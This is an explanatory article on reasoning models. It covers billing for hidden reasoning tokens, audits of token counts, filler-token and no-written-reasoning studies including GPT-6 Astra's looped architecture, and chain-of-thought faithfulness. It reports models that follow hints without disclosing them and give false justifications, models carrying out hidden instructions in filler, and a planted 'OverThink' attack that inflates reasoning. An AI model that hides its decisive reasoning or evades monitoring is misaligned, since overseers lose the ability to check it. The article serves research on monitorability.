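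The best test of whether such growth is useful comes from Nohara and colleagues, whose main training runs avoided GRPO's length bias by weighting every token in a group equally. The versions that wrote more were more accurate when judged by their most common answer, but often less accurate when judged by a single answer. The bias can't explain this result, so even without it, training with no length penalty produced some text that helped and some that hurt users who take only one answer.

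DeepSeek wanted to allow this growth. It notes that PPO usually penalizes the model at every token for departing from an earlier version of itself, and that these penalties add up over a long response and may keep responses from growing. GRPO handles the penalty separately, and DeepSeek also replaced the earlier version with a newer one every 400 steps so that the model could move further from where it began. DeepSeek acknowledges a drawback, listing "overthinking" on simple questions among R1's remaining faults.

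## What do customers pay for when the reasoning is hidden?

Customers pay for the whole reasoning trace, at the same price per token as the answer, whether they receive all of it, a summary or nothing. Anthropic charges for every reasoning token the model wrote and warns customers that the billed token count won't match the text they receive. Leaving out the summary makes the answer start sooner but doesn't make it cheaper. OpenAI and Google also charge for the full trace, according to documentation quoted in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025).

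Suppose a model writes 8,000 hidden reasoning tokens and a 500-token answer. This is what the output would cost at the standard rates in OpenAI's *Pricing* in September 2026, leaving out the charge for the customer's input:

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $50 | $1.20 |
| 8,000 hidden tokens | $0.40 | $0.0096 |
| 500 visible tokens | $0.025 | $0.0006 |
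| One million such calls | $425,000 | $10,200 |
| Extra charge if the hidden count is 20% too high | $80,000 | $1,920 |

The hidden tokens make up 94% of the bill. A customer can estimate the other 6% from the length of the answer, but has to trust the developer for the rest.

The price per token is also a poor guide to the price of an answer. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut Luna's price by roughly 80% in July 2026 and that newer reasoning models use far more tokens on long tasks. After an 80% cut, an answer that used five times as many tokens would cost the same as before.

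### The incentive to overcount

Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, treat this as a case of moral hazard, in which one party to a contract can act in ways the other can't observe. In simplified form, the developer's profit on a response is

$$U = p\,\tilde{n} - c\,n - d,$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens the model generated, $\tilde{n}$ the number the developer reports, $p$ the price per token, $c$ the cost of generating one, and $d$ the cost of disguising any difference. Revenue depends on the reported number and the main cost on the real one, so every invented token is nearly pure profit. Competition can make this worse. A developer that charges 20% less per token than a rival but reports 25% more tokens earns the same per response, while appearing cheaper.

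Their study is about visible text, where overcounting tokens takes some ingenuity. The same word can be split into tokens in several ways. If a model wrote "Damascus" as "Dam" and "ascus", the developer could report "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" and charge for four tokens instead of two. Customers could challenge an implausible split if the developer had to publish the probability of each token. Finding the longest split that still looks plausible is then NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it quickly in every case. But in their simulations, a simple shortcut raised the bill by up to 11.2% for a small Llama model with settings that made its output unusually random. With stricter limits on which tokens the model could choose, the increase fell to 1.8% or 0.28%.

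They propose charging by the character. They prove that if a bill adds up a separate charge for each token, charging by the character is the only way to remove the incentive to misreport how the text was split into tokens. A developer could set the price so that its average profit margin stayed the same, though it would earn more on some responses and less on others.

Charging per character would not solve the problem for hidden reasoning, because a customer who can't see the trace can't count its characters either. The developer wouldn't even need to find a plausible way to split the text into tokens, since the customer has no text to compare with the bill.

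None of this is evidence that any developer overcharges on purpose. Artola Velasco and colleagues used open-weight models to simulate a dishonest developer. Their formula leaves out the risk of lawsuits and lost customers if a company were caught.

A developer could also earn more without misreporting anything, by selling models that write more than they need to. Competition discourages this, at least when customers compare the cost of whole tasks. Training produces unnecessary text anyway, so a long trace isn't a sign that a developer is trying to charge customers more.

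### Checking a count without seeing the text

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an audit that checks the number of hidden tokens while keeping most of the trace secret. The auditor chooses an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The developer divides the trace into blocks and runs each token and each block through this model. A token's list and its block's list together form the token's fingerprint.

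The developer then puts the fingerprints into a hash tree. A hash is a short code computed from some data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes the hash. The developer hashes each fingerprint, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. It gives this final hash to the auditor, which commits the developer to the whole set of fingerprints. When a customer questions a bill, the auditor asks for a few randomly chosen fingerprints and the neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the final hash. For a trace of 8,000 tokens, checking one fingerprint takes 13 of these neighbouring hashes. If the developer billed for 9,600 tokens but built the tree from 8,000, it would have no fingerprint for token 9,000.

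A dishonest developer could get around this by adding 1,600 junk tokens before building the tree. The audit therefore also uses small neural networks to check whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer.

Sun and colleagues tested the audit on DeepSeek-R1 traces to which they had added random tokens, text copied from the same trace, or reasoning about other questions. When there were three fake tokens for every real one, the audit caught an average of 94.7% of the inflated traces. When only 10% of the tokens were fake, it caught 40.1%. The 20% overcount in the example above is much closer to the second case. Sun and colleagues argue that developers have less to gain from small overcounts, but this one would still bring in $80,000 over a million calls to GPT-6 Astra.

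Taken separately, the two relevance tests also wrongly flagged about 12% and 17% of honest samples. The full audit reduces this risk by checking more blocks before flagging a developer, but if the result is still wrong, the developer has to reveal the original text to show that it was honest. Some of these errors may be hard to avoid, because honest traces contain padding. Sun and colleagues gave a language model the honest blocks that had failed the answer-relevance test, and it also judged 36.7% of them to be unrelated to the answer. A relevance test can't easily distinguish text that a developer invented to inflate a bill from useless text that the model really wrote.

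The audit also needs the developer to build the tree, return the fingerprints and reveal a small share of the tokens. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* instead proposes predicting how long the reasoning should have been and comparing the prediction with the bill. The prediction can be based on the question and the answer, which the customer already has, so this approach requires much less from the developer.

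A predicted token count can't settle a dispute about one response, because the same model may write 2,000 tokens on one attempt at a question and 9,000 on the next. Averages over many calls are more informative. If predictions are typically off by 50% in either direction, the error in their average over 1,000 independent calls is only about 1.6%, so a 20% overcount would stand out. This works only if the predictions are right on average, because an update that made the model write 20% more would look the same as overcharging.

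### A bill nine times too high

A customer, rather than either kind of audit, found the clearest measured discrepancy. In July 2026, a user called Ben_B reported in *Gpt-5.6*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, being billed for about nine times as many tokens as the model had written. Ben_B runs a site where language models play chess. Each request asks for a single move, so the visible answer is about four tokens long and nearly all the output is reasoning. For one move, OpenAI reported 21,064 reasoning tokens but 466,818 output tokens.

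GPT-5.6 returned its reasoning in separate items, usually of about 512 tokens, while earlier models returned just one. The bill fitted a simple pattern, as if OpenAI's software had added the running total again after every item. With four items of 500 tokens, for example, it would add 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000, then the correct total of 2,000, and bill for 7,000. For $R$ reasoning tokens in $k$ equal items and $V$ visible tokens,

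$$\text{billed tokens} = V + R + \frac{R(k+1)}{2}.$$

A second user tried GPT-5.6 Luna and got a four-character answer with 3,624 reasoning tokens in seven items. If that answer counts as four tokens, the formula gives 18,124, the number OpenAI reported.

Under this formula, the overcharge grows roughly with the square of the reasoning length. That would explain another complaint, *GPT-5.6 charged me way beyond max possible tokens*, from a customer who described paying $250 for a single mathematics question. The reasoning had stopped at its limit of 128,000 tokens, but the bill was for 16 million. At 512 tokens per item, the formula predicts 16.2 million.

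This is strong evidence that the counts were wrong. Ben_B found no such gap in 1,269 similar calls to GPT-5.5. The account was charged about $320 when roughly $36 was due, and the charges matched the inflated counts to a tenth of a cent. The timing also suggests an error, because in the worst case the model would have had to write about 2,000 tokens per second to produce the billed tokens. Calculated from the reasoning count instead, the speed was 60 to 92 tokens per second across all 715 GPT-5.6 calls.

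Ben_B also accused OpenAI of billing double for o1, o3-mini and GPT-5.4 nano, but the evidence for this is less consistent. The post presents o4-mini as a correctly billed comparison, with a ratio of 1.01, yet the token totals listed beside it differ by 32%.

An OpenAI employee collected the details and passed them to a specialised support team, but by late July the company had not confirmed a cause in the thread. The pattern looks like a programming error rather than a scheme to overcharge, since each response also contained the correct reasoning count, which made the problem easy to find. If both numbers had been inflated, customers would have had little except timing to check them against, and normal variation in speed could easily mask a 20% overcount.

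OpenAI has also made mistakes in customers' favour. The News International's *OpenAI offers one-time usage reset after GPT-6.2 billing error* (2026) reports that the company undercounted usage for most users in November, during the launch week of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. After the correction, users reached their limits 40% faster on Astra and 25% faster on Sol. OpenAI did not charge them for the uncounted usage.

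### Padding caused by outsiders

An accurate bill can still include thousands of tokens that someone other than the customer caused. Many applications give a model web pages or documents written by strangers. *OverThink* (Kumar et al., 2025) showed that an attacker can plant a demanding extra problem in this material. The model works on the problem in its reasoning but still gives the user the expected answer, so nothing looks wrong.

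The largest reported increases in reasoning tokens were 46-fold on SQuAD, a test of questions about short passages, 27-fold on questions about current facts, and 12-fold on a test of multi-step reasoning. Coding agents used up to 12.7 times as many reasoning tokens. For a question that normally takes 200 reasoning tokens, a 46-fold increase would raise the cost of reasoning on GPT-6 Astra from 1 cent to 46 cents. The attacker earns nothing from this, but the application's owner pays more and its users wait longer. Delay may matter more than cost in a robot, the setting of *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026).

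Kumar and colleagues tried using software to detect planted instructions, filtering the outside text, and paraphrasing it before the model reads it, but found these defences largely ineffective. A cap on total tokens limits the cost of each request, but a capped request may end without an answer, which also serves an attacker who wants to disrupt the application. The application's owner can at least watch for requests that use far more reasoning tokens than similar ones. Finding the cause is harder when the trace is hidden, because the trace would show the model working on a problem that the user hadn't asked about.

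These attacks would also complicate an audit like CoIn. The model really does generate the tokens for the planted problem, and the developer counts them correctly, but they have little to do with the answer, so the developer could fail the relevance test because of the attacker's work.

### Why developers withhold the trace

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces partly for competitive advantage. Anthropic says summaries keep the benefits of reasoning while "preventing misuse". Sun and colleagues mention traces' wordiness and occasional speculation as reasons for hiding them, but put more weight on the risk that competitors will copy the model.

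The worry about copying is well founded. Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 of a company's traces to train s1. A company that published its traces would give competitors some of its most useful training data.

Critics of the billing system mostly accept this. Sun and colleagues argue that a developer can keep the text secret and still let an outsider verify the count. But their audit reveals a little of the text. To test how much this gives away, they gave a language model the fragments an auditor would receive and asked it to reconstruct the missing blocks. Its reconstructions shared almost no wording with the originals but scored 0.83 to 0.84 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. Sun and colleagues conclude that the core meaning survived. However, BERTScore is often high even for loosely related English texts, so the audit may leak less than they think.

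Customers who run the same kind of task every day and watch the total charge can reasonably compare models by the price of a finished task, without verifying the token count. An inflated count would make a model look expensive, just as a high price per token would. This comparison helps less with unusual requests, or with a counting error that appears after the customer has chosen a model.

A fixed price per answer would remove the developer's incentive to overcount reasoning tokens. But the developer would then pay for every additional token, so it would profit from making the model reason too little, and the customer couldn't see that either.

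## Can a model reason without writing its reasoning down?

Suppose a user asks a model for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and wants only the answer. To get 80, the model has to find 74 and 6 and add them without writing either number down. This is a small example of unwritten reasoning. Researchers test how far such reasoning can go in two main ways. Some put meaningless tokens between the question and the answer and check whether they help. Others allow no written working and look for the hardest problems the model can still solve.

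### Dots in place of reasoning

Filler tokens are tokens with no content relevant to the problem, such as dots or counting. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* reports that in tests from 2023, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common question-answering and mathematics tests with filler than when they answered immediately.

The paper's own transformers did benefit, because they had learned to use dots during training. One, with four layers and 34 million parameters, worked on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model gets a list of numbers, such as 01, 10, 73 and 27, and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero when it adds each column separately and keeps only the last digit. Here 10, 73 and 27 work, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both make 10, which ends in 0. With dots between the list and the answer, the model reached 100% accuracy. Without them it failed, even with five times as many training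 steps, and the gap widened as the lists grew to twelve numbers.

The puzzle suits filler because it splits into independent parts that the model can work on at the same time. Twelve numbers make 66 pairs. At each dot, the model can add up one pair in one layer and look for a matching third number in the next. It then checks at the answer position whether it found a match at any dot.

Filler such as dots can't lengthen a chain of dependent steps. In each layer, a dot can use only what it and the earlier positions computed in previous layers, so the number of layers limits the chain however many dots there are. Writing "97" in the repeated-squaring problem lets the model start its next step from that result, but a dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so it carries no result forward.

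A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, even if the number of filler tokens grows polynomially with the input's length. TC⁰ is somewhat larger than AC⁰, but it also contains only problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve. Filler can still let a transformer solve more problems within TC⁰, as it did with 3SUM.

The small model learned to use dots only when its training also included written solutions that split the puzzle into independent sums. Training it on solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results, as they do in most human reasoning, did not work. The paper therefore concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, though it left open that larger ones might.

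### Large models that use filler without training

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that several frontier models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, benefited from filler tokens without special training. On questions that chain three facts, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) summarises the results. Earlier research had mostly relied on training. For example, a special "pause" token improved results when developers included it from the start of training, but gave mixed results when they introduced it only during fine-tuning.

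Brauer and colleagues looked for the same effect in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two open-weight models whose internal activity they could examine. Neither model had been trained with reinforcement learning to write reasoning traces. Each prompt contained five worked examples with filler, then the question, the filler and the word "Answer".

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
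|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54%, 72% | – |
| Two facts | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21%, 24% | 27%, 36% |
| Letter of a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana, in India | 61%, 70% | 69%, 75% |
| System of equations | If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31%, 61% | 18%, 36% |

Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler. On the one-fact task, shuffled numbers or letters did roughly 10 points worse. Filler before the question didn't help, which makes sense because the model can't use the question when processing text that comes before it. The effect isn't universal among large models. Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on the letter task but not on addition.

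A model can also write its own filler. Brauer and colleagues took Kimi K2.5, which had been trained to reason, and blocked its reasoning trace. They gave it examples with filler and told it not to reason in words. It wrote the filler as instructed in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens.

### Finding the numbers behind the dots

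Brauer and colleagues then traced how information travels through the model. Without filler, the answer position in layer 40 of DeepSeek V3 gave 15.8% of its attention directly to the question. With filler, that share fell to 3–4%, and when the filler was 100 dots, the dots received 18%. The dots attended to the question and to one another, so information was moving from the question through the filler to the answer.

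To find out what information the dots held, the researchers applied the final layer's next-token calculation to earlier layers, as Chen and colleagues had done to identify deep-thinking tokens. In the two-fact task, the first number appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. Their sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, both numbers were usually still present but their sum was missing, so the error was in the addition.

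A number can be present in a network without affecting the answer. As a model processes text, it stores a set of numbers for each position, which it can use when processing later positions. To test whether what the model stored for the dots affected its answer, Brauer and colleagues took 500 pairs of one-fact questions with the same number to add but different facts. They replaced what the model had stored for the dots in one question with what it had stored for the dots in the other, and left the question itself unchanged.

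With 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's possible next tokens, and the model gave it as its answer in 13% of cases. On the systems of equations, the same transplant raised the other question's answer from about 236th to 15th place. It changed the model's answer in 35% of cases, but the model gave the other question's answer in only 6%. Most of the changes spoiled the answer without replacing it with the other question's.

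The clearest result came from a narrower transplant. In the two-fact task with 50 dots, replacing the whole filler region moved the other question's answer up by 70 places. Replacing only the 12 positions where the first number was most readable moved it up by 65, while replacing the other 41 moved it by only 12. The model's answer therefore depended on particular numbers stored at particular dots. The low rate of complete swaps suggests the model also used information from elsewhere, such as the unaltered question.

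Filler seems to make the model more reliable on chains of steps that already fit within its layers, without letting it handle longer ones. That would explain why the equations gained the most from filler, even though each step depends on the last and filler adds no serial computation. The chain in the example is short (51, 102, 81, 243, 164), while DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers and solved 31% of these problems without filler. Brauer and colleagues found that the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers with or without filler, but filler spread them over more positions. In written reasoning, by contrast, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down.

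Brauer and colleagues also tried to recover the intermediate values without knowing them in advance. For every dot, they computed the provisional predictions in the upper half of the layers and subtracted the average over all examples, which removed tokens that were always present. They added up the scores and gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to a second language model, which had to guess the intermediate values without seeing the question or the answer. The correct values were among its top two guesses in 82–94% of cases, depending on the task and model.

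That range counts only questions the model had answered correctly, and it is partly due to clues. On the two-fact task, the list for DeepSeek V3 might contain the name of an element as well as many numbers, which makes it easier to pick the right number. When the researchers removed everything except numbers, the success rate fell from 82% to 36%. An auditor could legitimately use such clues. The equations offered no such clues, and the numbers alone were enough in 82% of cases.

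Every value in these tests had a name, such as 74 or Chandigarh, and the models had no reason to hide it. An intention to mislead may not correspond to any single token, and a model trained to evade this kind of inspection could be much harder to read. The method also requires access to the network's internal activity, which developers of closed models don't give outsiders.

### Is extra computation really the cause?

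Better scores with filler don't prove that the model is using the filler to compute. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on two kinds of arithmetic with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. These are some of the results:

| Model | Nested arithmetic, without and with filler | Four-digit multiplication, without and with filler |
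|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8%, 57.0% | 71.8%, 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0%, 61.7% | 96.0%, 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5%, 32.7% | 70.6%, 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6%, 14.1% | 77.0%, 82.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0%, 9.7% | 69.6%, 69.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 improved much more, from 61.7% to 91.7% on nested arithmetic. But its developer's software doesn't let outsiders write the start of the model's reply, so the model had to produce the filler itself. The researchers warn that this may have affected which attempts counted.

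The best filler also varied with the model, the task and the number of worked examples. For Qwen3-235B, the kinds of filler that did the most harm with no examples gave the best results with ten. Filler can change how a model behaves as well as how much it computes. Lists of animals, fruits or colours cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from about 90% to nearly zero, because the model stopped giving short answers and began producing long ones.

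The strongest reason for caution is an experiment by Baherwani and colleagues, who blocked Qwen3-235B's filler positions from accessing any earlier text, including the question. Filler still helped on multiplication without worked examples, so the model can't have been working on the particular problem at those positions. The researchers suggest that filler may sometimes help by shifting the model's attention or the position of the answer, and they don't attribute its benefit to extra computation alone.

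This means that a gain in accuracy is weak evidence of unwritten reasoning unless someone has also looked inside the network. It doesn't undermine Brauer and colleagues' transplants, which showed that answers depended on the specific numbers stored at the dots. Those experiments used other models and tasks, and filler may well work in more than one way.

Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether filler could serve a purpose hidden from the reader. They told Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to reply "N/A" whenever the product was odd. It did so for 44.5% of the odd products with filler and 33.5% without, and its multiplication was no less accurate with filler. They describe this as working out a property of an answer the model has not yet produced. But this property is easy to work out, since a product is odd only when both numbers end in an odd digit. Filler gave Opus 4.5 no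 significant gain on two harder conditions, which depended on remainders after division by 3 and 7.

Qwen3-235B's score on the odd products went from 0% to 98.8% with filler, but its multiplication became much worse. The score covers only cases in which "N/A" was the right reply, so a model can also raise it by answering "N/A" too often. The researchers then tried to strengthen Qwen3-235B's use of filler through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but neither produced a benefit that lasted into testing. The experiments show that a model can use unwritten computation to follow a hidden instruction, but only a simple one that the researchers had supplied.

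### Measuring unwritten reasoning in human minutes

The no-CoT time horizon roughly measures how much a model can do without written reasoning. It is the time a person needs for tasks that the model solves this way with a 50% success rate. A model with a three-minute horizon may take less than a second to answer.

The broadest estimates come from *Think Fast*, a 2026 study that Ward, Gould and Woodruff describe in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The team tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 sets of problems in areas like mathematics, coding and software tool use. Prompts and restrictions on the reply format kept the models from writing any reasoning before the answer.

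To place each problem on a scale of human time, the researchers used existing records of how long people took, or ran small trials of their own. Where they had neither, they asked Claude Opus 4.7 for an estimate and gave it examples with known times. They then fitted a curve to each model's results. If $t$ is the human time for a problem, the chance that the model solves it is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}},$$

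where $h$ is the horizon and $b$ sets how quickly success falls as problems get longer. At $t = h$, the chance is one half. The curves can be quite flat. With a horizon of 19 minutes and $b = 0.55$, which is one of the fits for GPT-6 Astra, the model solves 80% of problems only if they take a person about a minute and a half.

GPT-5.5 could complete tasks about 3 minutes long without writing its reasoning down. The length of tasks that models can complete this way has doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. When models are allowed to write their reasoning, it has grown about twice as fast, doubling every 182 days for software work. The two trends diverged after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues attribute most of the progress since then to written reasoning.

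They also measured each problem in tokens, to avoid relying on human times. OpenAI's o3-mini tried each problem eight times, and they recorded its shortest successful reasoning trace. Without writing out any reasoning, GPT-5.5 could solve problems that took o3-mini about 1,500 reasoning tokens, and this figure had doubled every 437 days. The two scales agree, which makes the general trend more believable, but the value for any one model remains very uncertain. The confidence interval for GPT-5.5's three-minute estimate runs from 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

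The result could be too high because some questions test recall, and remembering an answer takes no reasoning, however long a person would need to work it out. It could also be too low because reasoning models have little practice at answering immediately, and a better prompt might improve their results. Ward and colleagues treat the horizon as a lower limit on what models could do without visible reasoning. The horizon does not measure how often models use this ability, and some models write out reasoning they don't need.

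### GPT-6 Astra

At a yearly doubling, GPT-5.5's three minutes would have become about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 by 2030. GPT-6 Astra may have covered that distance within months. In September 2026, the same team ran 37 of its sets of problems on the new model and published *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. The researchers told the model to give the answer as its very first token, without planning or checking, and confirmed that it used no hidden reasoning tokens. Here are some of the scores:

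| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, visual puzzles | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2, harder visual puzzles | 1% | 55% |
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, arithmetic puzzles on a grid | 3% | 15% |

Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 sets and scored an average of 19.5 points higher across all 37. Part of the improvement may come from the new prompt, which seemed to help. Astra also followed chains of ten lookups without an error, which is especially striking because each step depends on the one before.

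Astra's scores were too high for the method to work well, because it got at least 98% on ten sets of problems and the suite had few long tasks on which it could fail. The fitted curve put Astra's horizon at 2.5 hours, but the curve was so flat that it also implied 27% success on problems that take a person 96 hours. The team found this sort of result implausible, so it added ten imaginary sets of problems, lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on them. That lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. The team judges that the horizon is probably 15–40 minutes.

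The central estimate depends heavily on the choice of imaginary problems. It is 1.1 to 1.6 hours with one imaginary set, depending on how long the problems are, and 13 to 28 minutes with twenty. A reader of the post objected that the data didn't support the assumed zeros. The team replied that the original curve was uninformative and that Astra already did badly on some much shorter puzzles. The zeros seem plausible, but they make the answer partly a guess. The low end is firmer, since it stayed between 6 and 11 minutes in every version the team tried.

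Horizons also vary widely between tasks, which a single figure doesn't show. Sixteen of the sets gave usable estimates, ranging from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for judging from an AI agent's actions whether it was doing something harmful. The median was about 4 minutes, which is biased downwards because it excludes the sets on which Astra was nearly perfect.

Adding 500 counting tokens as filler after the question raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by another 12 points, to about 89%. Filler made no difference on tests Astra had already mastered, and ten counting tokens lowered its score on numerical questions about scheming by 14 points.

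The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) separately reached a similar estimate of 30 minutes for the horizon, after testing Astra on mathematics alone before release. According to OpenAI's safety report on the model, which *astra is hard to monitor* quotes at length, the institute warned that it had little time for testing and that contamination may have inflated the result, meaning that some of the problems or their solutions may have been in Astra's training data. Contamination matters more here than in most tests because a model that has memorised an answer gives it at once, which looks exactly like very capable unwritten reasoning.

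AISI published newer figures in December but did not withdraw its earlier concern about the general direction. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, Astra solved problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. At one doubling a year, that increase would take more than two and a half years.

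Contamination can't easily explain the whole jump. *Think Fast* keeps its collection of problems out of public circulation to prevent it, although some of its tests, such as GPQA, have long been public. If the lookup tables are arbitrary, perfect scores on chains of lookups would be hard to get from memorized answers. The exact number of minutes remains doubtful, but there is strong evidence that Astra can do far more than GPT-5.5 without writing its reasoning down.

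### Running the same layers more than once

A possible explanation appeared two days before Astra's release, when the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built the model with recurrent depth. An ordinary transformer runs each layer once per token. In a model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, some of the layers form a loop and process their own output again before the model produces a token.

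Suppose a model has 60 layers and runs the middle 20 three times. Each token then passes through 40 + 3 × 20 = 100 layers, but the model stores weights for only 60. 新智元's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026) describes Google research in which a model with $k$ layers run $L$ times came close to an ordinary model with $k \times L$ layers on many reasoning tasks. The article also mentions a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters that performed about as well as one with 50 billion.

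Each extra loop, unlike filler, lengthens the chain of dependent steps a model can carry out before it writes anything. In the repeated-squaring problem, more loops could allow more squarings. With enough loops, a model could in principle do long serial reasoning without writing it down.

TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes safety researcher Greenblatt as saying that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head", which he called extremely concerning. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, Kahn (2026) reports that several experts were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read how a model had reached its decisions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's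 few red lines.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". OpenAI's researchers said they had limited the use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki also said that the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*.

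If that is right, Astra is far from the case the experts fear. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4 had 100 layers. Astra could then fit at most 200 dependent layers of processing into one token. A 100-layer model could match that by writing one intermediate token, and with a trace of 1,000 tokens it could reach about 100,000. This comparison slightly understates what looping does, because a loop passes on the full list of numbers at each position, while a written token passes on only one word. Even so, doubling the depth cannot replace a long reasoning trace on a problem that needs one.

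The reply is OpenAI's own description, and the company promised more detail on the architecture later. The factor of two compares Astra with a model from 2023, but the jump that surprised people was from Astra's immediate predecessors. The reply doesn't show how much deeper Astra is than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some of the alarm was about Astra's short reasoning traces, which looping may not have caused. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, as translated by 机器之心, Raschka (2026) argues that a more capable model needs less text because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar results, and nobody takes this as a sign that Sol is hiding its reasoning. This is a good argument about length, but fewer written mistakes don't explain Astra's scores when it isn't allowed to write any reasoning.

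Neither side has decisive evidence about what caused the improvement in those scores. OpenAI attributes it to greater capability, not to the architecture. *astra is hard to monitor* accepts that capability explains a large part of it, but estimates that the earlier trend would have put Astra's horizon at 5 to 9 minutes instead of 30. The obvious test would be to train the same model with and without loops and compare the horizons, which only OpenAI is in a position to do.

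In November 2026, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al.), which reported that models reason better without writing when their basic training makes them better at predicting text, and also after some changes to their architecture. Pachocki had said in September that monitoring would get harder for reasons that did not depend on architecture. The findings partly support him, since better prediction alone improves unwritten reasoning, but they also show that architecture can matter.

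## Does the written reasoning show what decided the answer?

A model can work something out without writing it down, so even pages of reasoning can leave out what decided its answer. Faithfulness is how far a reasoning trace reports the factors that produced the answer. Nobody can list all of those factors for a network with billions of weights, so researchers usually introduce a known one and check whether the model mentions it.

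### Hints that models follow but don't mention

In a hint test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and it picks, say, B. They ask again with a hint that the answer is C, and the model switches to C. They then check whether the model mentioned the hint in its trace. If the hint changes 40 answers and the model mentions it in 10 of those traces, the disclosure rate is 25%.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic found that rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hints 39% of the time. Some hints were harmless, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. Others were more worrying, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system and could decide whether to use the answer it found there. On prompts that included this message, Claude mentioned the hint 41%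 of the time and R1 19%.

Traces that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it to save space. But this doesn't show that longer reasoning makes a model less likely to mention the hint. Question difficulty could account for much of the gap, because models write more on harder questions and also tended to mention the hint less often on them. A model that switches to a wrong answer may also need more words to argue for that answer than to say a professor suggested it.

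Rewarding models for correct answers to hard mathematics and coding problems at first made them more likely to disclose that they had used a hint. The disclosure rate then levelled off at 28% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and at 20% on the harder GPQA. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of questions, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often wrote a false justification instead, such as a long explanation of why fish increases the risk of cancer.

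Disclosure rates depend heavily on the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 74.8% of the hints it followed, nearly double Anthropic's figure. The 2026 study used more explicit hints and counted a broader range of mentions as disclosure, and the hosted model may have changed between the two studies. Comparisons within one study are more reliable. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned cues significantly more often than models without reasoning training.

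### Cues that arrive through tools

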